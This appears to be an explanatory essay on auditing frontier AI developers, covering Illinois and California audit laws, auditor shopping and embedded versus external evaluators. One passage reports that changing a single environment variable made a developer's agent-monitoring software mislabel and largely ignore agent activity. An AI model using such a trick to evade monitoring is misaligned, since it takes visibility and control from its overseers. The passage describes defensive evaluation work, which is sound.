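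Evaluators need a right of access that developers can't cancel. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an evaluator write down in advance what evidence it needs, and that an arbitrator settle disputes. They borrow this from the EU's Digital Services Act, under which large platforms must give vetted researchers some of their data but can propose alternatives. They would also let an evaluator report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. That option discourages a developer from hiding evidence only where it needs a favourable finding before release.

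### Three state laws on auditing

State legislatures have begun to regulate auditors before settling most of these questions. Kalkar and colleagues describe laws that Illinois and California passed in 2026.

| Law | Must a developer have an audit? | Who approves the auditors? | Main date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year, if it is a large frontier developer | The law names no licensing body | Audits begin in 2028 |
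| California SB 813 | No | The state's Government Operations Agency | Verifiers need a designation by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No | Auditors register with the same agency | Registration by 2029 |

Illinois requires AI developers to hire auditors but does not license those auditors. California will license verifiers, though developers will not have to hire them. A developer could use a California verifier for its Illinois audit if the verifier also met Illinois's requirements for competence and financial independence.

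SB 315 has two weaknesses as a check on developers. First, it requires the developer to "retain" the auditor, so the company under review chooses its reviewer. The auditor must be financially independent, which helps, but an auditor with no shares in the developer may still want to be hired again the next year. Second, the audit covers compliance with the law, which mainly requires a developer to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, so a developer that follows a weak plan could pass.

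SB 813 requires a firm seeking the state's designation as a verifier to show "expertise, independence, and documented methods", so the state can turn away a firm with no real method. AB 1405 does less, since the public can mainly use its register to see who the auditors are. Neither the two California laws nor the Illinois law gives auditors the power to stop a release.

Connecticut's pilot programme will approve up to five verifiers. To encourage developers to volunteer, it lets those that pass use the result as supporting evidence if they are sued. This also gives developers a reason to look for the verifier most likely to pass them.

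### Whether auditors would race to please developers

The laws enact a modest version of an older idea. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments make developers buy oversight from competing private regulators. The government would set the required results, license the regulators and check that they achieved them. Since the private regulators could pay high salaries and change their methods quickly, they might keep up with AI better than a public agency. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, later proposed a voluntary version in which developers that accept private oversight would gain protection from some lawsuits.

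The risk is that the developer will choose the least demanding regulator. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The crisis had many causes, but researchers have studied the effect of competition more directly. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), found that as the agency Fitch gained market share, its two larger rivals gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less well. Similarly, Victor Bennett and colleagues found in 2013 that garages testing cars' emissions in New York State passed more cars when they had more competitors nearby, and that drivers whose cars failed were more likely to go elsewhere next time.

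Neither study randomly assigned competition, but the two industries are so different that the shared result is hard to dismiss. In both, the customer chose and paid the tester. The danger therefore seems to come from testers competing to please the party under review. If an administrator assigned the work, auditors would compete to please the administrator instead, and a good administrator would reward the ones that found real faults.

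A licensing body could also make leniency unprofitable. Suppose an auditor can win a contract worth $10 million by going easy on a developer, and its licence is worth $100 million in future profits. Leniency is profitable unless it carries at least a 10% chance of losing the licence. To create that risk, the licensing body has to repeat some audits with its own experts, so the government still needs to hire experts even if private firms do the audits.

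The threat of withdrawing a licence is also weaker when there are few auditors. If a state has licensed only three and withdraws one licence, the other two may not be able to take on the work, and developers will miss their annual audits. Financial regulators had this difficulty after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 and left large companies with four big auditors instead of five. A discussion draft in Congress would weaken the deterrent further by protecting auditors from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. A careless auditor would then have little to fear except from the body that licensed it. Without this protection, though, a small non-profit might not dare to examine a trillion-dollar company, because a lawsuit over one mistake could bankrupt the non-profit.

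### Expertise and distance

Stricter separation can also make evaluators miss flaws. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. The employee found that changing a single environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it starts, made the monitoring software mislabel an agent's activity and largely ignore it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator who stayed outside the company and tested the finished model over the internet would almost certainly have missed it.

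Charnock and colleagues use this episode to argue for keeping evaluators inside a developer permanently. They also think it would be impractical to exclude everyone who has worked for a frontier developer, because few others have the skills. To manage the remaining ties, evaluators would disclose their conflicts, rotate between companies and wait before taking a job with a developer they had assessed, as senior American bank examiners must for a year. Colleagues who had not worked inside the company would review their findings. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months, and report unresolved dangers to the company's board and, in the most serious cases, to a government.

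Kalkar and colleagues are wary of embedding evaluators inside developers. They fear that these evaluators will end up answering the developers' questions, and that nobody will study what happens when a hospital or an employer uses the model. The two papers are mostly about different risks, so they disagree less than this suggests. Somebody worried about agents escaping from a test needs to know about Anthropic's environment variables, but an employer deciding whether to screen job applicants with a model doesn't.

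For the risks inside developers, a legislature could combine the access rights from one paper with the payment system from the other. An outside administrator would choose the evaluator and pay from a common fund. The evaluator would have a legal right to work at the developer's offices, and the developer could redact secrets but not unfavorable findings. This wouldn't require many more experts than the current arrangements, since the same people would do the work and someone else would pay them. It would have prevented OpenAI from setting the dates of METR's investigation, and it would have let Anthropic host evaluators without hiring a business partner.

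An administrator, a licensing body, an arbitrator and several evaluators would all have to recruit from the small pool of experts that developers already draw on, so dividing oversight among them would not create a second group who think differently. If they all hired former colleagues, every stage of oversight could have the same blind spot. Part of the fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would go to training and to new evaluators. Some of these evaluators could come from fields such as accident investigation or computer security, where people learn to look for failures without first working for an AI company. They would need time to learn how the models work, and for the first year or two they would probably miss faults that an insider would catch.
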